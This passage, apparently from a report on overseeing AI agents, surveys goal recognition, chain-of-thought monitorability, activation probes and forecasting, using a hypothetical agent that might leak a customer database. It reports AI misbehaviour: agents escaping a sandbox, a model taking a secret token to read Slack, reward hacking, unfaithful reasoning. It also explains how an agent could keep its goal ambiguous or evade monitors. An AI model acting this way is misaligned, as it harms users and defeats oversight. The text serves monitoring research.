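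The same reasoning applies to the database. After the export, the company could watch the folder from which files leave its network. Suppose 90% of leaking agents would move the export there within the next five steps, but only 5% of honest agents would. If the export appears there in that time, the probability of a leak rises from 5.8% to 53%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.6%.

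Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on grids where an observer with a limited view had to work out which of three destinations an agent was heading for. One observer searched for the agent and followed it, but learned nothing from the places where it had looked and found nobody. It identified the destination by the end of the task in 66% of cases on the easiest grids and 16% on the hardest. Another observer also used these empty views as evidence and moved towards the agent's most likely position. It succeeded in 82% of cases on the easiest grids and 60% on the hardest.

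A more sophisticated observer simulated future moves before choosing one. It succeeded in 86% of cases in one of the easy settings but only 30% in the hardest. On large grids it could look only about four steps ahead on average, often too few to reach a point where it would see the agent.

The researchers assumed that the agent did not know about the observer and would not react to it. If a leaking agent knew that the company was watching the outgoing folder, it could use another route, and the company would learn very little from an empty folder. Choosing at random what to watch would help, as it does for reviews.

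### Making goals separate sooner

The company can also change the system so that different goals require different actions earlier. Keren, Gal and Karpas proposed this approach, called goal recognition design, in 2014. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of initial steps that an optimal plan for one goal can share with an optimal plan for another. A lower number means that an observer can tell the goals apart sooner. The designer looks for changes, such as removing an action, that reduce this number without making the optimal plans for legitimate goals worse.

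Suppose company policy requires a backup before every repair, and exporting the table is the only way to make one. The optimal repair plan and the optimal leak plan then both start with an export, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 1. Seeing an export now lowers the probability of a leak from 1% to 0.7%, because every honest agent makes one but some leaking agents use another route.

The company could replace the export tool with one that saves a backup directly to a locked server. The most efficient repairs would then start with that tool, while a leak would start with copying records to a log or a package. The worst-case distinctiveness would fall to 0, and honest agents would lose nothing if the new tool were as efficient as the old one. Zhang and colleagues mention a later version of the approach in which the observer makes such changes while the agent is working.

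An agent whose goal includes both a repair and a leak is harder to expose by redesigning its environment, because it can finish the repair first, and until then its actions may be identical to an honest agent's. If the repair takes 20 steps, the worst-case distinctiveness is at least 20, and no change that leaves the repair possible can force the agent's actions to differ sooner. The company could instead close the session as soon as the database passes its speed test. The agent would then have to start the leak before finishing the repair, while the company can still compare its actions with those a repair requires.

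### A goal missing from the list

Meneguzzi and colleagues define the problem so that the agent's true goal is always on the list. If it isn't, the error won't show in the probabilities, just as with a missing type. For the agent with the full disk, which exports the table and later uploads it to free space, the company estimates a 29% probability that the goal is a leak and a 71% probability that it is a repair.

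A crude remedy is to add "something else" to the list, with a prior of 5% and a likelihood of 0.5 whatever the agent does. After the export and upload, "something else" is the most likely explanation, at 51%, followed by a repair at 34% and a leak at 15%. The company still doesn't know what the agent wants, but it has a reason to ask. The likelihood of 0.5 is arbitrary, and a higher value would make the company ask about honest work more often.

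A language model could read the log and add goals to the list that nobody at the company had considered, such as freeing disk space. A planner could then calculate how well each goal fits the logged actions. Language models can also judge the log directly, without an action model, as the monitors in *PreAct-Bench* did when they forecast misconduct from the actions seen so far. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods that rely on language models for this reasoning are often hard to interpret and struggle to anticipate intentions, but their experiments did not test such a method.

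### An agent that stays ambiguous

A planner can also choose actions that make its goal easy to recognise. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström do this for robots that work alongside people. The robot prefers the plan that best distinguishes its goal from other goals an observer might consider. An agent that wanted to hide its goal could use the same calculation in reverse and prefer steps that fit an innocent goal as well as its real one.

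Keeping its goal ambiguous usually takes an agent extra effort, because the least revealing plan is rarely the easiest. But the database agent may need no extra effort, because the index rebuild that reduced the suspicion raised by the export was work the company had asked for anyway. The formula also assumes that every agent prefers plans that take less effort, so it underestimates how often an agent trying to hide its goal would take such a detour.

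The company could ask its agents to work legibly, for instance by making backups only with the tool that saves them to the locked server. If honest agents then exported the table in only 2% of repairs, an export would raise the probability of a leak from 1% to 27%. An agent that wanted the leak could use a log instead of an export, so the company would need similar instructions for logs and packages.

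## Plans stated in the model's written reasoning

Most current agents run on reasoning models, which write text to themselves, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that can read this text may not need the list of goals or the model of available actions that goal recognition requires. Before its first command, the database agent might write, "Export the customer table now, then send the file out once the index job has finished." The monitor would then see the plan while the records are still in the database. It could also recognise a fourth route that nobody at the company had thought of.

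Suppose half of leaking agents write something like this before the export, and the monitor wrongly reports such a plan in 1 of every 1,000 honest jobs. If the prior for a leak is 1%, a reported plan raises the probability of a leak to 83%, compared with 5.8% after an export alone. If the prior is 0.01%, a reported plan raises the probability to 4.8%, which justifies asking the user but not halting the agent. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence, and lowers a prior of 1% only to 0.5%.

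The written reasoning can also clear an agent of suspicion. The agent with the full disk would probably write that it was moving the file to free up space. The company's list of goals didn't include that explanation.

### What a model must write and what it tends to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, gives two reasons to expect a model's plan to appear in its written reasoning. The task may be too hard for the model to complete without writing its reasoning down, or the model may tend to write it down even when it doesn't need to.

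The first reason comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier language models. To produce each word, a transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes something down and reads it again. A network with 100 layers that each perform one step can perform at most 100 consecutive steps before it writes a word. A calculation that needs 1,000 consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the text at least nine times.

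This doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the text, though Korbak and colleagues expect that people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. It also doesn't guarantee that the text includes the incriminating part of the reasoning. A model could write out the difficult technical work and work out the harmful part only in its activations.

Route 1 has only two steps, and a capable model can remember without notes that an upload comes after an export. A monitor looking for route 1 therefore depends on the model's habit of writing things down. Building the records into a package while avoiding several checks, however, might take real planning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, probably require extended reasoning, but they call this an open question.

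This habit has been strong enough to help monitors. Models that exploited flaws in their training often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack", and OpenAI's long-running model stated why it was disguising a credential. Korbak and colleagues cite a March 2025 study by Baker and colleagues to support the view that monitors can catch misbehaviour more effectively by reading the reasoning than the actions alone. They also note that nobody knows how many of these successes depended on habit. A later model might lose the habit, or suppress it if it knew about the monitor.

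### Measuring how much a monitor can learn

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers compare the monitor's answer with a known correct one. There are three types of test, which would look something like this for the database agent:

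| Type of test | What the monitor has to work out | A version for the database |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the task, such as an added hint, affected the model's answer | Did a planted note lead the agent to export the table? |
| Process | Which steps the model took, on a task with few possible solutions | Which of two repair methods did the agent use? |
| Outcome property | Whether the result has a property that a grader can check | Did the agent put customer records in the package? |

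The score is called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. In its usual form this is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR is the share of positive cases that the monitor recognises and TNR is the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A perfect monitor scores 1, a coin toss 0.25, and a monitor that raises an alarm every time 0. Unlike F1, the score therefore gives no credit for constant alarms. But a monitor that catches 90% of leaks with a false-alarm rate of 1% scores 0.891, and so does one that catches 99% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When leaks are rare, the second monitor would bury its overseer in ten times as many false alarms.

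Monitors generally did better when the tested model wrote more, and those that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, earlier OpenAI research found that a relatively small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which could be acceptable for a task such as an overnight database repair.

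In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure the text more directly, using a language model to judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the same answer. Several frontier models of the time scored highly on hard benchmarks. The researchers say the scores measure how models write by default, not how they write when trying to evade a monitor. An agent could also explain clearly and completely how to export a table without mentioning why it wants the file.

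### When the text leaves out the reason

A model's account of its reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about how to answer test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

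These percentages may overstate the problem. Zaman and Srivastava found in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures. A model can also follow a hint without writing out any steps, so the experiment tests whether models habitually mention hints and reveals little about tasks they can't do without writing.

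In a more recent test, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra performing simulated security tasks. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning or give the number of records, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

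The reasoning may have led the monitor to judge the violations acceptable. In AISI's earlier simulations, described in the system card, Astra mentioned the limits of its assignment in its reasoning in every run of one selected group, yet often then broke them. A monitor that took such a mention as a sign of good behaviour would not flag those runs. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

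A company can guard against this effect by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full record, and responding if either raises an alarm. In AISI's test, the two together would have missed at most 19% of violations, but they would also have raised every false alarm that either raised on its own.

### Training pressure on the text

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually rewards the final result, not the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that a model would learn to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. If developers also penalise such statements, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues, citing Baker and colleagues, warn that this kind of training may make the text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

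Indirect pressure may have a similar effect. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning. If developers use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks and then fix them, the flaws most likely to remain after several rounds are the ones that models exploit without mentioning them in their reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues don't rule out training the reasoning, because some forms might make a model much safer while reducing monitorability only slightly. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declines during training.

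Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to improve the text without training against a monitor. They reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The standard measure of this is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the reasoning, Y is the output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output beforehand, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. For an agent, a lot would depend on what counts as the output. "I will now export the customer table" predicts the next action perfectly and reveals nothing about the upload.

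### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors the reasoning and tool calls of its coding agent, Codex, when its own employees use it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) describes the expanded system that the company announced in October 2026. For some other kinds of traffic, classifiers on the model's activations first select what to review. Internal Codex traffic skips this stage and goes straight to an AI reviewer.

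The reviewer reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI plans to run checks at least every 30 minutes. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. The system alerts people when they may need to intervene.

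OpenAI tested the system by replaying the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026), the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after the point at which the alert came in the replay. The replay was a favourable test because OpenAI had built the expanded system after that incident. In a real case in September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

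That is fast enough to interrupt a day-long attack. But the database agent could export and upload a table within a single turn, so the company would still need its rule against unapproved transfers.

The system card gives figures from a simulation of internal Codex use, in which OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the final turn of 54,218 past tasks with simulated tools. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

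Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered that level. This is mildly reassuring about long harmful plans, but each model performed only one turn per task, and a plan may take many turns.

The drop from 73 flags to 34 may overstate the improvement, because the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra tends to write less of it. If the monitor caught 80% of serious cases in GPT-5.6 Sol but only 37% in Astra, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. Tests that didn't depend on the reasoning suggest much of the improvement is real. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

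### Less to read in newer models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released in September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, this is mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. The gap narrows when both models write at length, but it remained in two of the tests because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that an inserted cue had influenced. Monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, but monitors given everything generally did worse.

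Both reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for reading the text have become weaker. Astra can do far more with its reasoning switched off than earlier models could, and AISI's tests suggest that it can complete tasks about ten times as long this way. It also seems less likely to write its reasoning down when it doesn't have to.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes tests in which models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports that most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and that reinforcement learning made them much worse at it. Six months later, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or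 parts of words) long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide misbehaviour, the model sometimes escaped detection, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed for a task. A model's control over its reasoning is also an imperfect warning sign by itself. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

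OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links the decline in monitorability to ordinary progress. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without writing out their reasoning, and some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers expect this reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

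One such design is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing each word. With four loops, the 100-layer network could perform 400 steps before writing, and the 1,000-step calculation would have to pass through the text only twice instead of nine times. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this technique. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is confident that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its text.

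*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small looped models. When the models were told to evade monitoring, more loops made their reasoning less informative on some science and engineering questions but had little effect on the other five tasks. Monitoring the reasoning still worked much better than monitoring actions alone.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The system card adds that OpenAI will not accept a decline in monitorability beyond some limit without new evidence that its models behave well in situations outside their training, but it doesn't state the limit. A company that uses such a model can set its own limit, for example by having the agent ask for approval whenever it tries to export customer records after writing almost no reasoning.

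## Looking for plans in the model's internal activations

A model that writes little still has to compute its next action. For each token it reads, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, each list has 5,376 numbers. If the database agent has decided to upload the customer table, these numbers may contain a trace of that plan even when the plan doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

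If a researcher can predict the upload from the agent's activations just after the export, this shows only that the activations contain information about the upload. If changing those activations stops the upload, that information also helped cause it. Neither result shows that the agent's objective is to leak the file, because an agent whose objective is to store a backup elsewhere would also plan an upload.

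### Reading a future word

The usual tool for decoding activations is a probe. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

s = σ(u · h + c),

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, u is a list of weights, c is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit u and c on examples with known answers and leave the model itself unchanged. To predict a later word, the probe gives a score to every word the model could write.

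Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained such probes on open models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary text, the probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The model received a first line ending in a word such as "fright" and had to write a second line that rhymed. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes reading the activations at the line break did far better than the eight-token probes did on ordinary text. They also did better than probes placed one token later. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

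A probe that predicts a model's later output from its activations has not necessarily found a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later numbers, but the model needs no plan to write them. Ma and Rui add that information about the rhyme may collect at the line break just because the model attends to the previous word there, whether or not anything later uses it. In the database example, a probe that seems to predict uploads might only be detecting the user's mention of an outside server.

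A flexible probe may also compute the answer itself from information in the activations. To avoid this, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compress the activations into a small set of codes and measure the mutual information between codes from different parts of the computation. They found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. They also found that the activations retain information about correct answers that the model did not give. This could mislead a monitor, because an agent that considered uploading to a public storage service but decided against it might still leave a trace of the upload.

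### Testing whether the information has an effect

Activation patching tests whether a model's activations at a given position affect its later output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, for instance a first line ending in "fright" and another ending in "fear". During the "fright" run, the researcher replaces the activations at one position with those saved from the "fear" run. In one of Ma and Rui's tests, the second line then ended in "appear", so the activations from the "fear" run had determined the rhyme.

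They did this with five pairs of prompts and 20 completions for each pair. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position:

| Model | Last word of the first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In all three models, a probe could detect information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. The other two apparently get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they need it. Someone relying on the probe alone would have concluded that all three had a plan at the line break.

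In Gemma-3-27B, the effect moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position to another, account for about 90% of the effect that Ma and Rui got by replacing the line break's activations at the best single layer. That single-layer effect is estimated at 63%, but the estimate is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (confidence interval 48% to 78%).

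A monitor can still use a signal that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, just as smoke is evidence of a fire. But such a signal is less dependable, because it may disappear when the agent gets a different kind of task or when developers penalise it in training, as incriminating statements in the written reasoning may.

### Planning a word or improvising it

A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as the word "rabbit".

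Nainani and colleagues devised a two-part planning test that uses these features. The first part is a decoding test of whether a feature points to a later token. The second is a causal test of whether suppressing the feature early changes the text that leads to that token. Improvised tokens pass only the first part.

Besides the couplet about the carrot, the researchers tried the method on 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs of values by the second value. A feature promoting the digit 1, the index of the second value, was active eleven tokens before the model wrote the digit. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.

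An earlier version of the same model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one task, it had features for both a correct formula and a wrong one at the same time, and suppressing the features for the wrong formula led it to the right answer. A plan found in the activations may therefore be one of several, and the model may not carry it out.

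The test cannot yet give a warning, because the researcher has to know the later token before looking for it. Nainani and colleagues suggest searching for features that promote tokens not yet in the text, but they have not tried this. Suppressing a feature also sometimes turned the output into nonsense, making it impossible to tell whether the suppression had removed a plan or just broken the model.

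Hanna and Ameisen define planning more strictly. An internal representation of the planned word must cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to prepare for it in the preceding text (backward planning). They looked for both in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders.

One task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", but the choice of article depends on the noun. Only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for the planned noun were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made it much more likely in sentences that the middle-sized models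 had got wrong.

Couplets were harder for the models. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly good given that the best of them rhymed only about 60% of the time without interference. But they did not build the rest of the line around the new rhyme. With the last word removed, the altered line led into the new rhyme no better than the original line had. Even the largest models seldom planned several tokens ahead.

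These are small models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, planned its rhymes, and planning grew stronger with size within the Qwen3 family, so current frontier models may plan considerably further. Outsiders can't check this because the methods require access to the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning, since a model trained that way has to continue from its own earlier outputs.

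### A plan that researchers could read and change

The clearest evidence of a longer plan comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a network that learned the game without a built-in planning procedure.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, which way the network would later push a box from that square. Together, the predictions form a route for each box. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probes predicted different pushes, the network's later pushes changed too, so the route was part of what caused the moves. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down and right, then revised the route before acting on it. The researchers found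 little evidence that it compared several plans and chose the best.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the same network in more detail. Many of the network's channels, which are sets of activations laid out like the board, directly represent how strongly the network tends to move in a given direction, soon or later in the level.

Sokoban is a favourable case because the board has a limited number of squares and boxes move in only four directions, so researchers can train a probe for every possible push. Nobody can list every action available to an agent with a command line. A company could instead train probes for a few harms, such as customer records leaving the company, without trying to decode the agent's whole plan.

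### From one word to days of tool use

In a long database repair, thousands of tokens may separate the export from the upload, and many of them will be tool results the model hasn't seen when it exports the table. There is little evidence about plans on this scale, and what exists is not encouraging for monitoring.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how much a model's activations reveal about its upcoming reasoning. Even in a model trained for the tasks, the top five predictions from its activations included the correct token more than half the time for only the next two tokens. The paper found no precise overall plan early in the reasoning.

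*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studied agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The researchers replaced an agent's plan with another and measured how much this changed the agent's activations at each later action. The effect at the second action was about a quarter as large as at the first. A probe would therefore have its best chance of detecting a plan immediately after the agent makes it.

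When the agent reasons in writing before it acts, it may be better to read its activations even earlier, before that reasoning begins. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the planned moves from the model's activations. The activations held more information about later moves before the model reasoned, and more about the next move afterwards.

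The activations may never contain the whole of a plan that lasts for days. An agent could keep the plan in a file of notes, or work out each step from the record when it gets there. The company would then learn more by reading the notes than by probing for the complete plan.

### A probe that judges whole trajectories

*Agent Safety From Within* instead uses probes to judge whether a trajectory is harmful. Its detector, TACIT, grew out of an experiment with matched pairs of trajectories. The two trajectories in each pair contain the same messages and the same final action, and differ only in the description of the tool that the agent calls. One description omits some information, and this omission makes the call unsafe.

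The researchers gave these pairs to three guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. They measured rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the unsafe trajectory gets the higher score. The guards' own output scores did no better than chance, which is 0.5. But a probe that used a simple direction in the models' activations reached accuracies of up to 0.94 in the guards and up to 0.98 in general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the accuracy fell to about chance, so the probe was not just detecting the edit.

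A monitor with a rank accuracy of 0.98 can still raise mostly false alarms when unsafe trajectories are rare. If the scores of safe and unsafe trajectories followed two bell curves of equal width, this monitor would detect about 72% of unsafe trajectories at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 1 unsafe trajectory in 10,000, only about 0.7% of its alarms would be correct. Real performance could be worse, because matched pairs remove all the other differences between tasks, while a deployed monitor has to use a single alarm threshold despite them.

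TACIT fits a classifier to the activations of an ordinary language model as it reads a trajectory. The researchers tested it on six benchmarks and scored it by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for unsafe trajectories and the F1 for safe ones. These are the results with Qwen3-4B as the reading model:

| Monitor | Average on the six benchmarks | Average when TACIT had not trained on the benchmark |
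|---|---|---|
| TACIT, combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT, one linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| AgentDoG, the best existing guard | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 38.4 | 40.8 |

In the first column, TACIT had trained on other trajectories from the same six benchmarks, while the guards ran as released. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B on the same data to write its verdict as text, it scored about 84. Most of TACIT's 24-point lead over AgentDoG therefore comes from the training data, and reading the activations adds only about 2 points.

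The second column is a better guide for a company whose database repairs don't resemble any of the benchmarks. In that column, the lead shrinks to less than 5 points. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reading model, the single probe scored 58.3, below AgentDoG.

TACIT takes about 40 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard, so a company could run it after every action. The detection scores are all for complete trajectories, however, and don't show how early it would detect a leak. The probe in *PreAct-Bench* was nearly useless when it had only the early steps.

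### Whose activations the probe reads

TACIT runs the agent's finished record through its own copy of Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and reads that model's activations, not the agent's. Some of the test trajectories came from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. TACIT's score therefore reflects only what can be inferred from the record. The score can be accurate, and the method works even when the agent's own activations are unavailable, but it can't detect an intention that has left no trace in the record. If an honest agent and a leaking agent have produced the same log so far, TACIT gives both the same score.

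A probe on the acting agent might tell them apart. The company would need the model's weights, which it has if the agent runs on an open model. It could compute the activations afterwards from a log of every token the agent read or wrote, because the same model produces practically the same activations whenever it reads the same text. Some defences already work inside the acting model. For example, *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that steers an agent towards a safe action before each step but does not report what the agent was planning.

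Training a probe to detect a harmful goal would also require examples of agents that have one. The company could tell one copy of its agent to leak the records and another to repair the database, then train a probe to distinguish them. But the probe might learn to detect the instruction to leak, which would be missing from the prompt of an agent that acquired its objective in training. The probe might also react whenever an agent considers a leak, even if the agent is honest and trying to prevent one. A more convincing test would use models that acquired different objectives in training and compare them while they take the same first steps.

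Behaviour alone can suggest a goal where there may be none. In one version of their grid, Arghal and colleagues left a key but removed the door it opened. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. The key may only have distracted the agent, since keys usually matter in such puzzles, but an observer might conclude that the agent wanted it.

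Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broad behaviour, such as making a particular suggestion, and tracing it back to the features that caused it. A researcher could use this method to study why the agent exported the table, and see whether features for backups or for outside servers contributed more. The researcher would first need to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen could not try the method on complex tasks because the models they studied were not capable enough. None of the probing and patching experiments described above identified a harmful goal inside an agent.

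### Running the agent ahead

The company can also forecast what an agent will do by running a copy of it in a copy of the database. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares this approach with reading the agent's internal state, using four kinds of agent trained to play Sokoban. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, search for good moves with an explicit model of the game. The third, the same type of network as in the probe experiments, shows signs of planning without an explicit model. The fourth, IMPALA, does not plan.

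A prediction counted as correct only if it matched all of the agent's next five moves. For MuZero, 40% of predictions were correct when the predictor was given only the board and the current move, and 87% were correct when it was also given the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most. For the other two agents, hidden activations improved the predictions only moderately.

For those two players, Chung and colleagues also trained a separate model of the game and ran each player inside it for five moves. This gave better predictions than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the simulated game was almost identical to the real one. They then made the models of the game worse, for instance by using a smaller network or making some of the player's moves fail at random. Predictions from the simulation generally lost more accuracy than those based on explicit plans. An agent in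 a faulty simulation can meet situations unlike any in its training and behave differently.

Chung and colleagues also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a square they had painted blue, a colour that had no effect on its reward. Activations from the two players without an explicit model did not improve this prediction, probably because tracking the blue square did not help those players earn reward. The same problem could arise with the agent whose disk is full. If its objective doesn't depend on whether a storage service is public, its activations may contain nothing about exposing the records, in which case a probe for leaks would find nothing. A simulation would still show the file arriving in a public place.

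Simulating a long job can take a lot of compute. If the agent would go on to leak in 5% of runs from its current position, the company needs about 60 simulated runs, each repeating the rest of the job, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. The copy must also be realistic enough that the agent doesn't behave differently in it.

*SPORK* (2026) describes a kind of look-ahead that takes much less computation and is designed to make agents faster. At the start of a turn, before the model has reasoned, the system forces a copy of its output to begin with a tool call. With Qwen3-32B, the forced call named the right tool in 75% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but its arguments were exactly right in only 8% to 84%. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, the arguments were right 7.6% of the time at the start, 61% after four fifths of the reasoning, and 97.5% at the end.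 The company might therefore learn from an early forecast that an upload is coming, but not whether the agent will send a performance chart or the customer table.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) used repeated runs to train a forecaster that needs only one run afterwards. They had a small reasoning model answer each question ten times. They then trained a copy of that model to read a single answer, with its reasoning, and predict how often the model would give the same answer again. A second forecaster predicted how the answer would change if part of the question were missing.

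Both forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They also beat simple signals taken from one point in the model, such as the probability it gave to its answer. They did worse without the reasoning text, and when the researchers started from a randomised network instead of the original model. The text therefore contains information about future behaviour that an ordinary reader misses, and the model's weights help extract it.

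The questions were word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles, so the study doesn't show that the method can forecast a series of tool calls. In the database example, the company could take many partly finished jobs, simulate the rest of each one several times, record how often it ended in an upload of customer records, and train a forecaster on the results. This approach would work best for harms the agent causes fairly often. If an agent leaks records in 1 of 10,000 runs, ten simulated runs from each of 100 jobs would have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one leak for the forecaster to learn from.

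## Plans divided among several agents

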